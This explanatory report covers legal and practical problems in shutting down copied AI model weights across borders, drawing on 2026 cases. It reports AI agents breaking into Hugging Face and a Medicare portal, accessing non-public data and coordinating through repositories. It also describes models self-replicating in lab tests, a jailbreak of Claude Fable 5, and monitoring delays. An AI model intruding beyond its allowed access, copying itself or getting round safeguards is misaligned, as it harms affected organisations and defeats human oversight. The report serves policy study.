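# Shutting down illegitimate copies of AI models across borders

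## What shutting down copied AI models across borders involves

A trained AI model is a set of computer files. Anyone who copies those files onto suitable machines can run the model in any country without the company that made it. A cross-border shutdown is an attempt by courts, regulators, police or other public bodies to stop copies that are held without lawful authority and run in more than one country. No public report of a completed shutdown had come to light by late October 2026. One may still have happened, since a company that had lost its files, or an intelligence service that had helped recover them, would have reasons not to disclose it. What people know about the law and practice comes from related cases.

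### Weights, copies and derivatives

The files hold the model's weights. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes these as billions of numbers that are adjusted during training and represent what the model has learned. Running the trained model to produce outputs is called inference. Anthropic, for example, keeps the weights of its Claude models private and lets customers send requests to the models, so it can watch for misuse and ban accounts. Other developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Users run these open-weight models on their own hardware, so the developer sees little or nothing of how they are used.

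Training an AI model takes far more hardware than running it. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that do most AI computation, but a single cluster of a few GPUs can run the result. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that argues for limits on AI development. He estimates that the weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. An ordinary weight file has no link back to its developer, so a copy will still run if the developer goes bankrupt or switches off every server it owns. Engineers have proposed tying models to particular hardware so that copies won't run elsewhere. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) places this idea in its lowest class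 of technical readiness, for methods that have no working prototype.

An illegitimate copy is a copy of a model's weights that someone holds or runs without lawful authority. A derivative is a model made by further training or otherwise altering a copy, so its weights may no longer match the original's. Derivatives are common. CFG's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* counts thousands of versions of open-weight models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face with their safeguards deliberately removed. Those versions began as published files, but a thief could alter a stolen file in the same way, and a search for the exact original would then miss it.

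Distillation falls outside both definitions. In distillation, a rival collects a model's answers and trains a cheaper model on them. American AI companies have warned the authorities about this practice (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). The rival does not obtain the original model's weights, so the developer may have a legal complaint but cannot base it on someone's possession of its files.

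### Cutting off users, stopping inference, deleting the file

People use "shutting down" for three acts with different effects. The first, cutting off users, closes accounts or blocks an address but leaves the model intact. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts how Anthropic withdrew two models from all customers in June 2026, after the US government had barred foreigners from using them, and had restored access by 1 July. Cutting off users does nothing against someone who runs a stolen copy privately, because the holder is the only user.

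Stopping inference ends a model's computation on a particular machine, but the file stays on the disk and the holder can load it again. Blocking a model's access to a system does not stop inference. In July 2026, AI agents (models equipped to carry out actions on computers) that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July, but they turned back to OpenAI's own systems and carried on until 19 July, when OpenAI began to shut down the runs, according to ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents*.

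Deleting a model's weights removes them only from the disks that are wiped. Ordinary training puts many instances of the weights on many chips and saves numerous intermediate versions, so even an honest developer has many copies to delete. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem, since a state could destroy every copy it had and still be unable to prove it to a rival. An order to "shut down" a model, without further detail, therefore doesn't specify what the recipient must do or how anyone would confirm that it was done.

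### How a copy becomes illegitimate

Theft is the most straightforward way to get an illegitimate copy of a model. An intruder or an employee can take the files, or an attacker can reconstruct them from physical signals the hardware gives off as it runs, a method called a side-channel attack.

A leak begins when a developer gives a limited group lawful access to a model's weights and somebody passes them on. Barnett thinks that authorities might still intervene while few people have the weights, although they would struggle to verify that nobody had copied the files further. Once thousands of strangers have downloaded them, the model is as hard to recall as one that its developer published on purpose, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, states flatly that nobody can recall published models. The two cases still differ legally, because someone who downloads a published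 model and keeps to its licence holds a legitimate copy.

AI agents have so far been shown to copy models without permission only in laboratory tests. In May 2026 Palisade Research published a test in which it told models to replicate across a chain of computers with deliberate security holes. Success over the whole sequence had risen within a year from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Only Alibaba's models copied themselves. In their successful runs, the Claude and GPT models broke in and installed Alibaba's Qwen, because their own weights are not public, according to Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026). Experts told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would probably attract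 attention.

Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, writes that AI agents outside the laboratory have already broken into other systems and out of a test environment, but classes full escape as hypothetical. The discussion under *But have the weights left the server?*, a forum post from July 2026, gives one reason. An agent that escapes from the machine where it executes commands has not necessarily reached the servers that store its weights, and limits on outgoing data make the weights harder to extract.

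The last route is retention, where a lawful copy becomes unlawful because its holder keeps it after being ordered to delete it. A November 2025 ruling by the Regional Court of Munich comes close to this. Gizmodo's *OpenAI's smackdown by a German court hints at what's next for AI* reported that the court told OpenAI to stop storing certain song lyrics. The court had found infringement in the model itself as well as in its outputs. A company that kept an unaltered model after such an order became binding would arguably hold an illegitimate copy, even though nobody had stolen it. This is only arguable because the order concerned the lyrics rather than the whole model, and because an appeal was almost certain, according to TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*.

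### Unlawful in one country, lawful in another

One week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London reached the opposite conclusion. Getty Images, a photograph agency, had argued that the image generator Stable Diffusion was itself an infringing copy of its pictures. English law can treat electronic storage in any medium as a copy, so the court had to decide whether the model's weights stored the pictures. It accepted expert evidence that they held learned statistical patterns instead. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) quotes the size comparison of about 220 terabytes of training data to 3.44 gigabytes of weights.

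The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* describes the two rulings as a direct contradiction. Osler's *German and U.K. courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright* (2025) suggests more cautiously that results may depend on the evidence, on how easily a model produces infringing outputs and on each country's copyright law. That caution seems right, because the courts examined different models, one for text and one for images. The rulings therefore do not establish that a single file is unlawful in Munich and lawful in London, though they make that outcome easy to foresee. In that case, an English host asked by a German claimant to remove the model could reply that it was breaking no English law.

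Countries have less room to disagree about theft, since most punish breaking into computers. But the legal position of someone who later bought or downloaded the file in good faith may still vary by country.

### Who can do what

Courts can issue injunctions, which order a party to act or to stop acting, and warrants, which authorise searches and seizures, but they depend on others to carry these orders out. Regulators can give orders to the companies they supervise and penalise disobedience, within their statutory powers. Police can enter buildings, seize machines and arrest people. Cyber agencies, such as CISA in the United States and the NCSC in the United Kingdom, defend networks and coordinate incident response. They usually warn and advise, but Australia's signals directorate went further and cut the Russian hosting company Zservers off from its servers after tracing stolen medical-insurance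 data there, according to ITPro's *The Zservers takedown is another big win for law enforcement*.

The cloud provider, which rents out computers for customers to run their own software on, often has the most direct control. Its contract allows it to suspend a customer or switch off a machine without waiting for a judge. The developer can stop the model on its own servers but cannot directly shut down a copy on someone else's computer. It also holds the original weights, which an investigator could compare with a suspect file.

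An operation in October 2026 against Virtualine, a "bulletproof" host that marketed its refusal to cooperate with police, shows how these roles divide. Dutch police seized dozens of servers at a data centre in Limburg, taking hundreds of rented virtual servers offline, while the FBI and German police pursued suspects and cryptocurrency, Cybernews reported in *International crackdown takes bulletproof hosting provider offline*. Virtualine had sold a protection plan under which it promised to respond to an official request by moving the customer's server to an unconnected shell company and restarting it there, according to Help Net Security's *FBI seizes Virtualine, bulletproof hosting provider that promised to shield criminals* (2026). Within hours of the seizure, Virtualine wrote that it could rebrand and resume business in a day or less. Someone running a stolen model could buy the same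 service, so an order addressed to a host works poorly unless the company is willing to cooperate.

### Making rules, judging and enforcing

International lawyers distinguish three powers of a state. It can make rules, including rules about conduct abroad that causes harm at home. Its courts can decide cases, including cases against foreign companies that have enough connection with the country. It can also carry out orders by compulsion, a power called enforcement jurisdiction, but ordinarily only within its own borders. In 1927, in a dispute between France and Turkey over a collision at sea, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without a rule that permits it. A judge in California can therefore declare a copy in Frankfurt unlawful, but an American marshal cannot enter the data centre and shut the copy down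 unless Germany agrees. The formal way to ask Germany to act is a request for mutual legal assistance.

States therefore look for targets within their own jurisdiction. The US Justice Department took down three piracy sites run from Bulgaria by seizing their domain names, which the operators had registered in the United States, according to Geo News' *Zamunda, ArenaBG, and Zelka seized by US over pirated movies*. Bulgarian authorities searched 30 addresses in Bulgaria. One of the sites stayed reachable through a backup domain, Zamunda.se. In 2026, American investigators similarly obtained warrants covering US-registered domains, virtual servers and other infrastructure used by four networks of hijacked devices. Canada and Germany took action against the operators at the same time, according to Alaska Native News' *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets for attacks targeting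 victims worldwide*.

Shutting down copied models across borders requires separate action in each country where they run. If copies run in five countries and only four cooperate, the fifth still has a working model, and anyone with access to it can send the file abroad again.

### The seven steps

A complete shutdown would have to pass through these steps, though some may overlap or run in parallel:

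1. Establish that the copy is illegitimate. Someone must show that the file is a copy or derivative of a particular model, and that its holder lacks authority under a law that counts where the file sits.
2. Locate it, down to the machine and the person or company in control of that machine. Copies on private hardware are especially hard to find.
3. Find a legal power that allows a particular body to give this order to this party.
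4. Serve the order on someone whom it binds. If an agent made the copy and pays for its own computing, there may be no operator to serve, and the owner of the machine is the likeliest substitute.
5. Carry it out, by cutting off users, stopping inference, deleting the file or some combination. Timing matters, since a holder who learns of one seizure can move the remaining copies.
6. Verify that the copy has stopped and that no other survives.
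7. Allow review or restart. The order may rest on a mistake, and a lawful service may have gone down with the unlawful copy. Perez finds that current provisions for stopping AI almost entirely neglect the conditions for reopening.

Perez also offers some evidence on why harmful AI systems are not stopped. He had two language models from rival companies code about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he retained, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, what was missing depended on the type of harm. With deepfakes, fraud and similar cases, somebody could have intervened but mostly lacked clear legal authority. With vehicles, robots and autonomous agents, the technical means were mostly missing. The incidents did not involve copied weights, and the two models may have misclassified some of them. Still, efforts to stop an illegitimate copy could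 plausibly face a legal obstacle when the copy stays on a rented server abroad and a technical one when an agent is moving it around.

No known case covers all seven steps for a copied model, but the closest ones each test a few. Government orders forcing a company to withdraw a service test how quickly a cooperative provider can comply. Court orders with worldwide effect test whether a legal power reaches parties abroad, and operations against malicious software test whether police in several countries can locate and disable many machines at once.

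## The 2026 intrusions at Hugging Face and Medicare

In June and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running internally broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and into Hugging Face. The agents acted on other people's computers while the models ran under OpenAI's control. Neither OpenAI's account of its response nor the accounts from Hugging Face and Australia report that any model weights left OpenAI.

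The two cases show how long it took to find out who was behind an intrusion and to warn the right people. An attempt to stop a copied model would also require both steps, though neither case shows anyone shutting down an illegitimate copy.

### Tracing the Hugging Face attack

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on 13 July without knowing where it came from. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company could not identify the model behind it. It thought the attacker might have bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used an open-weight model that had none. By 16 July, Hugging Face had closed the security holes, replaced the stolen credentials, hired outside forensic specialists and reported the incident to law enforcement agencies, which it did not name.

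The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer. It wanted to know whether the attack had affected its data there, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. On 19 July an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity connected with a test of its models' hacking skills. The staff who responded saw no link to Hugging Face at first.

OpenAI found the link on 20 July. The agents had been storing material in an account on an outside service, and the files OpenAI had preserved from that account included Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the storage account and the network name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI told the public on 21 July in a statement that it kept updating as its review continued (OpenAI, 2026).

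So the attribution came from matching two sets of private evidence. Hugging Face apparently had a server name that pointed to OpenAI, but it is unclear from the published accounts when its investigators found the name or whether they had recognised it. Before 20 July, a judge willing to order the attacker to stop would have had no name to put on the order. Hugging Face could defend its own servers without knowing who was attacking them. But someone trying to stop a stolen model on another company's servers would need to know who was responsible, and a thief would be unlikely to come forward to compare credentials.

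Attribution might also have come sooner. On 27 June, OpenAI staff had traced suspicious scanning of the company's research network to the same kind of test, and advised that the run did not have to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warning signs that the company missed or did not act on. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

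Much of this timeline comes from OpenAI's own account. OpenAI published its 37-page report on 26 August, 37 days after it made the connection. On the same day, METR, which tests the abilities of AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, published a 91-page analysis. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, so their analysis covers the attack but hardly any of the response. OpenAI did engage CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate key findings. Hugging Face had also published its own account before it or OpenAI knew that OpenAI was involved.

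### Stopping the agents while keeping the evidence

Responders to an intrusion want to remove the intruder at once, but the traces it leaves may be the only way to identify it. OpenAI stopped the active tests shortly after it began investigating the alert, and it had the contents of the outside storage account copied before they disappeared from public view. In the first hours of 20 July, its staff also removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 software repositories that the agents had been using to exchange messages. The preserved files contained the credentials that led OpenAI's staff to Hugging Face. If staff had deleted those files, they might still have made the connection another way, such as through the server name, but probably later.

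Hugging Face rebuilt the machines that the agents had compromised, which would ordinarily destroy evidence, but it kept a log of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions. When it tried to analyse the log with leading commercial models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, and says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model there also kept the stolen credentials in the log on Hugging Face's systems. A police force or cyber agency examining a stolen model could face the same refusals, so it would need to have a suitable model of its own ready beforehand.

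By 23 July, OpenAI staff reported that they had shut down all work using the family of research models mainly responsible and had locked down the weights. On 25 July, the company stopped all training and inference related to the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July, it found another checkpoint (a version saved during training) from the same family, which had little traffic, and shut that down too.

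That last discovery is perhaps the most useful detail for anyone planning a shutdown. OpenAI owned the models and had authority over everyone using them, yet it still missed one version for six days after staff reported the work finished. An investigator looking for copies on strangers' machines would start with far less information.

OpenAI moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from where researchers had kept them and began changing the encryption keys, but it did not destroy the weights. This goes further than stopping inference but not as far as deleting the file. It keeps the model available as evidence and allows a mistaken decision to be reversed, but it works only if people trust whoever holds the keys. A court could hardly trust a thief to keep a stolen model in restricted storage, so it would need someone else to hold it.

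### The Medicare portal

The Medicare intrusion went unnoticed for much longer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of government emails and text messages, which an Australian minister released on 23 November. The intrusion took place between 4 and 5 a.m. Canberra time on 19 June, which was still 18 June in the United States. An agent that OpenAI had set to research medical spending got into the portal and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

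After the Hugging Face attack, the company began reviewing billions of past runs. During that review it found the intrusion, which it had recorded internally by 12 August. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at its public address for reporting security flaws. Staff found the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. After the weekend they began testing whether the flaw was real, and they confirmed it on 15 September. They told the Australian Signals Directorate at 5.26 that afternoon and took the portal offline at 6 p.m. The prime minister's office heard about the intrusion on 19 September.

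These are the resulting delays, with Medicare dates in Canberra time:

| Interval | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| From intrusion to OpenAI's discovery | 9 days (11 to 20 July) | Up to 54 days (19 June to 12 August) |
| From discovery to telling the victim | Same day | At least 29 days (to 10 September) |
| From intrusion to telling the victim | 9 days | 83 days |
| From notice to closing the way in | None, as Hugging Face had already done so | 5 days (to 15 September) |
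| From notice to a parliamentary hearing | No comparable hearing | 26 days (to 6 October) |

OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay in the Medicare case, but the Australian government added to it. After the email arrived, the government took five days to switch off the portal and another four to tell the prime minister's office, its AI Safety Institute and its national cyber coordinator. It switched off only the portal. Officials had no evidence that the agent still had access, so they were closing a way in that it had used 88 days earlier.

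Unlike Hugging Face, Services Australia apparently did not know that someone had attacked it. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at the hearing on 6 October that the breach might never have come to light without his company's email. In September the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had described the agents' contacts with three other Australian websites as entirely normal, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, within at least five federal and state government sites. The government's knowledge of the incident depended heavily on what OpenAI chose to look for and report.

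Kwon said OpenAI delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*, he also said staff had not contacted any minister because they treated the matter as technical and looked for technical counterparts. He told the inquiry that the company would now notify those affected even when it had only partial information, and that it had alerted New South Wales to a later intrusion within 48 hours.

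Early notice seems clearly right when a developer's own AI agents carry out an intrusion, since the developer loses little if its warning turns out to be incomplete. Early notice is riskier when someone has stolen a model, because a warning to a hosting company abroad may reach the customer running the copy before anyone is ready to act.

### The part played by police, courts and cyber agencies

Government bodies did little in July. In their accounts of the response, neither company mentions a warrant, a court order or the involvement of a cyber agency, and the only police contact either mentions is Hugging Face's report. The president's technology adviser was briefed and monitored events, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Two members of Congress responded with the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill to let federal officials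 order a shutdown. Perez credits the Hugging Face stop to a private firm's own defences, which is consistent with the record.

In Australia the signals directorate had a larger role, though it too relied on requests. It contacted OpenAI's Australian team on 16 September, helped arrange a call with the company's security staff in San Francisco for 22 September, and assisted the forensic investigation. The published timeline includes no orders to OpenAI. The security chief of Services Australia planned to seek the company's agreement not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent, which suggests that governments, like companies, may have reasons to keep an incident quiet.

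ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reported that the government had set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether to refer the incident to the police. But the Australian Federal Police later told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. That article also says the agent got in without breaking any current law. The police, however, gave only a procedural reason for not investigating, and Australian law does prohibit computer intrusions. It seems unsettled whether that law applies to a company whose agent broke in without anyone intending it. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that criminal law needed to account for the actions of AI systems.

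### Whom a developer must tell

OpenAI, which learned of the Medicare intrusion in August, told Australia about it voluntarily. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, a Czech report, notes that in November companies could still decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents. That month Australia's government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review into the breach. They include compulsory reporting of AI incidents within a fixed time, some protection from penalties for companies that report promptly, and a new regulator that could fine companies and test their models. The review also proposed making it a crime for a company to develop a model that engages in harmful activity if the company fails to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru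 companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*.

The government plans to legislate in 2027 and has not said how soon companies would have to report intrusions. A reporting law would have done little to shorten the first 54 days, because OpenAI could not report an intrusion it hadn't noticed. It could have shortened the 29 days after that. Enforcing the law against a US company would be a separate problem, although OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they would welcome compulsory reporting.

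Two American states have already passed laws requiring AI developers to report safety incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, gives developers of the most capable models 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires reports to state officials within 72 hours.

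California's definition of an incident is narrow. As enacted, it covers theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model only if death or bodily injury results. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls. The deception counts only if it shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The Medicare intrusion would probably fall outside all of these categories, and the theft of a leading model's weights might too, unless it led to death or injury.

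The recipients of these reports can do little to stop a model. California's emergency office can pass a report on to other state agencies or the federal government, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties from a developer that fails to report, but neither power takes a model offline. Perez finds that state AI laws in general impose duties to report, assess or disclose without giving anyone authority to interrupt a system. California's law also does not require the developer to tell the owner of the affected system or a foreign government, so OpenAI could have reported the Medicare intrusion to California without telling the Australian government.

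That is a practical problem as well as a legal one. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Finding the right address is hard when the recipient might be a ministry, a state health department or a small company. The Medicare email shows what can happen when a developer uses a public inbox.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

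Governments could also pass warnings to each other. On 25 September 2026 the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a communication channel for incidents involving "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI, and hold a regular dialogue on its risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. In the quoted passages, neither government defines an incident or commits to acting on a warning. 星島日報's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reports that days before the announcement, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described plans for an emergency hotline and for agreement on major risks, including agents that escape control.

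Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, which may or may not count as the promised exchange. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), citing China's state news agency, reports that Xi said the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Before the trip, Bessent still described the incident channel as something the talks aimed to establish, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The accounts of the summit mention neither a formal session of the dialogue nor a working channel.

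A working channel would probably be most useful for copies running in a country that American courts and police cannot reach, because the evidence could go straight to a government able to act there. It would still depend on the developer to report intrusions. The US government could not have warned anyone about the Medicare intrusion before August, because OpenAI did not know about it, and after that the government would have needed OpenAI to report it.

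## Claude Fable 5 and Nayara Energy, two services cut off across borders

No government is reported to have ordered OpenAI to stop its agents in July 2026. A month earlier, the US government gave Anthropic a binding order about two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and within five hours the public lost access to Fable 5 worldwide. In July 2025, European sanctions led Microsoft to cut off Nayara Energy, an oil refiner in India, apparently without any order addressed to Microsoft. Neither case involved an illegitimate copy, but in both, a decision by one government or bloc stopped a service in countries that had no part in the decision.

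### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners, for defensive cybersecurity.

On the evening of 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards). At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials then spent hours trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5.

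The government reportedly gave Anthropic a 90-minute deadline by phone before issuing any written order. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, demanded that both models be taken down and mentioned a "national security threat" without giving details. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports the same deadline, also from a source familiar with the company, so the two reports may not be independent. The models were still running when the deadline passed at 2.30 p.m. The written order arrived at 5.21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and took effect immediately. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

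The order was a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It required Anthropic to have a licence to export, re-export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Under these rules, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, or any organisation incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic's foreign employees in America therefore lost access too. The company faced financial and civil penalties if it disobeyed, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026).

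American customers could lawfully have kept using both models, but Anthropic withdrew them from everyone because it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality on the spot. If it had kept verified records of its customers' identities, as some proposals would require of cloud providers, it could have cut off fewer people.

### Getting the models back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic travelled to Washington that weekend to meet White House officials. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. It exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic then restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure.

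The model with fewer safeguards came back first. That makes sense if the main difficulty was knowing who the users were, because Anthropic could give the government a list of Mythos partners but not of its public users.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after withdrawing it. Anthropic could restore access quickly because it had only cut off users and still had the weights. It is less clear when every Mythos partner abroad regained access. On 30 June, Anthropic was still discussing wider access for foreign partners with the government. In its 1 July update, Anthropic said access to both models "is now restored", but S&P Global (2026) reported more than two weeks later that the Commerce Department had "partially reversed" the restriction.

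Anthropic made concessions in the meantime. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says this blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, prompt warning of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

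The company's account mentions no set standard for ending the controls. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives had asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to lift the order and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). The models seem to have come back through negotiation. A company that thinks an order is mistaken can negotiate, but it cannot know in advance what will be enough to get it lifted.

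### What the government feared

Officials told Axios that they acted because of the reported jailbreak, and that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences. In *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) reports a second reason from one unnamed source, a suspicion that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. He told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call".

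Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was minor. Amazon's researchers had used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration code. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had seen the report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that Amazon's researchers had asked the sort of questions that people defending a system normally ask.

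If Anthropic's comparison is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep people from the abilities described in Amazon's report, since they could get them from models that stayed online. But Anthropic ran the tests, and officials may have worried more about future jailbreaks than this one. Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of a model's hacking abilities. Whether that risk justified withdrawing the model at once depends on how likely someone was to find one within weeks, and neither side has published an estimate.

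Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected that this had been done by a letter that gave no specific reasons. It wanted a transparent process set out in statute. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used rules designed to keep American technology away from foreign armies and spies. Legislators have since proposed laws specifically for shutting down AI.

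### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, so its legal grounds are known even though the Commerce Department did not publish it. Lutnick relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also relied on a regulation that lets BIS tell a particular company that it needs a licence because its product might otherwise reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lawyers call such a notice an "is-informed" letter. Kessler testified that these letters don't need the approval of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. That helps explain how an order could follow within a day of Amazon's call.

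The letter covered foreigners from every country, which is hard to reconcile with a regulation that concerns a defined group of countries. The law firm Mayer Brown thinks the fear of foreign military intelligence had some factual basis, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds unprecedented.

A second difficulty is that letting someone use a model may not count as an export. Releasing technology or source code to a foreigner counts as an export even inside the United States, but someone who uses Fable 5 never receives the model's weights or code. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control as long as the provider transferred no technology or source code. Congress is considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think BIS lacks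 that power now.

The government's best reply is probably that access lets a foreign rival distil the model. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program with great effort, but the rules still do not treat giving a foreigner in America the finished program as an export. It would be odd to treat model access more strictly because someone might extract something from it with similar effort. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested that individual answers could count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to make controlled goods. That would avoid the problem that users receive answers rather than the model, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and named no such goods.

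The objections are much weaker when someone hands over the weights, because the recipient then has the technology itself. According to the Harvard essay, this is probably a release under the rules. Export control therefore fits the transfer of a model file better than it fits the online service the government used it against.

No court has settled these points. Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It asked the court to cancel the order, saying it had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion claimed a contractual right to the model and argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July, in *Legal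 Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, that Legion had dropped the case after the government withdrew the order.

The power may affect companies even though no judge has tested it. Kessler told Congress that developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not share new models with the government under a nominally voluntary June executive order. OpenAI had already limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

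### Microsoft and the Indian refiner

The EU adopted its eighteenth package of sanctions against Russia on 18 July 2025 and published it the next day. The package listed Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner in which the Russian oil company Rosneft held 49.13%. The listing froze any Nayara assets within the EU's jurisdiction and barred anyone bound by EU law from making funds or "economic resources" available to the company. Under European Commission guidance, services can count as economic resources. Christakis (2025), in *When Governments Pull the Plug*, recounts what happened next.

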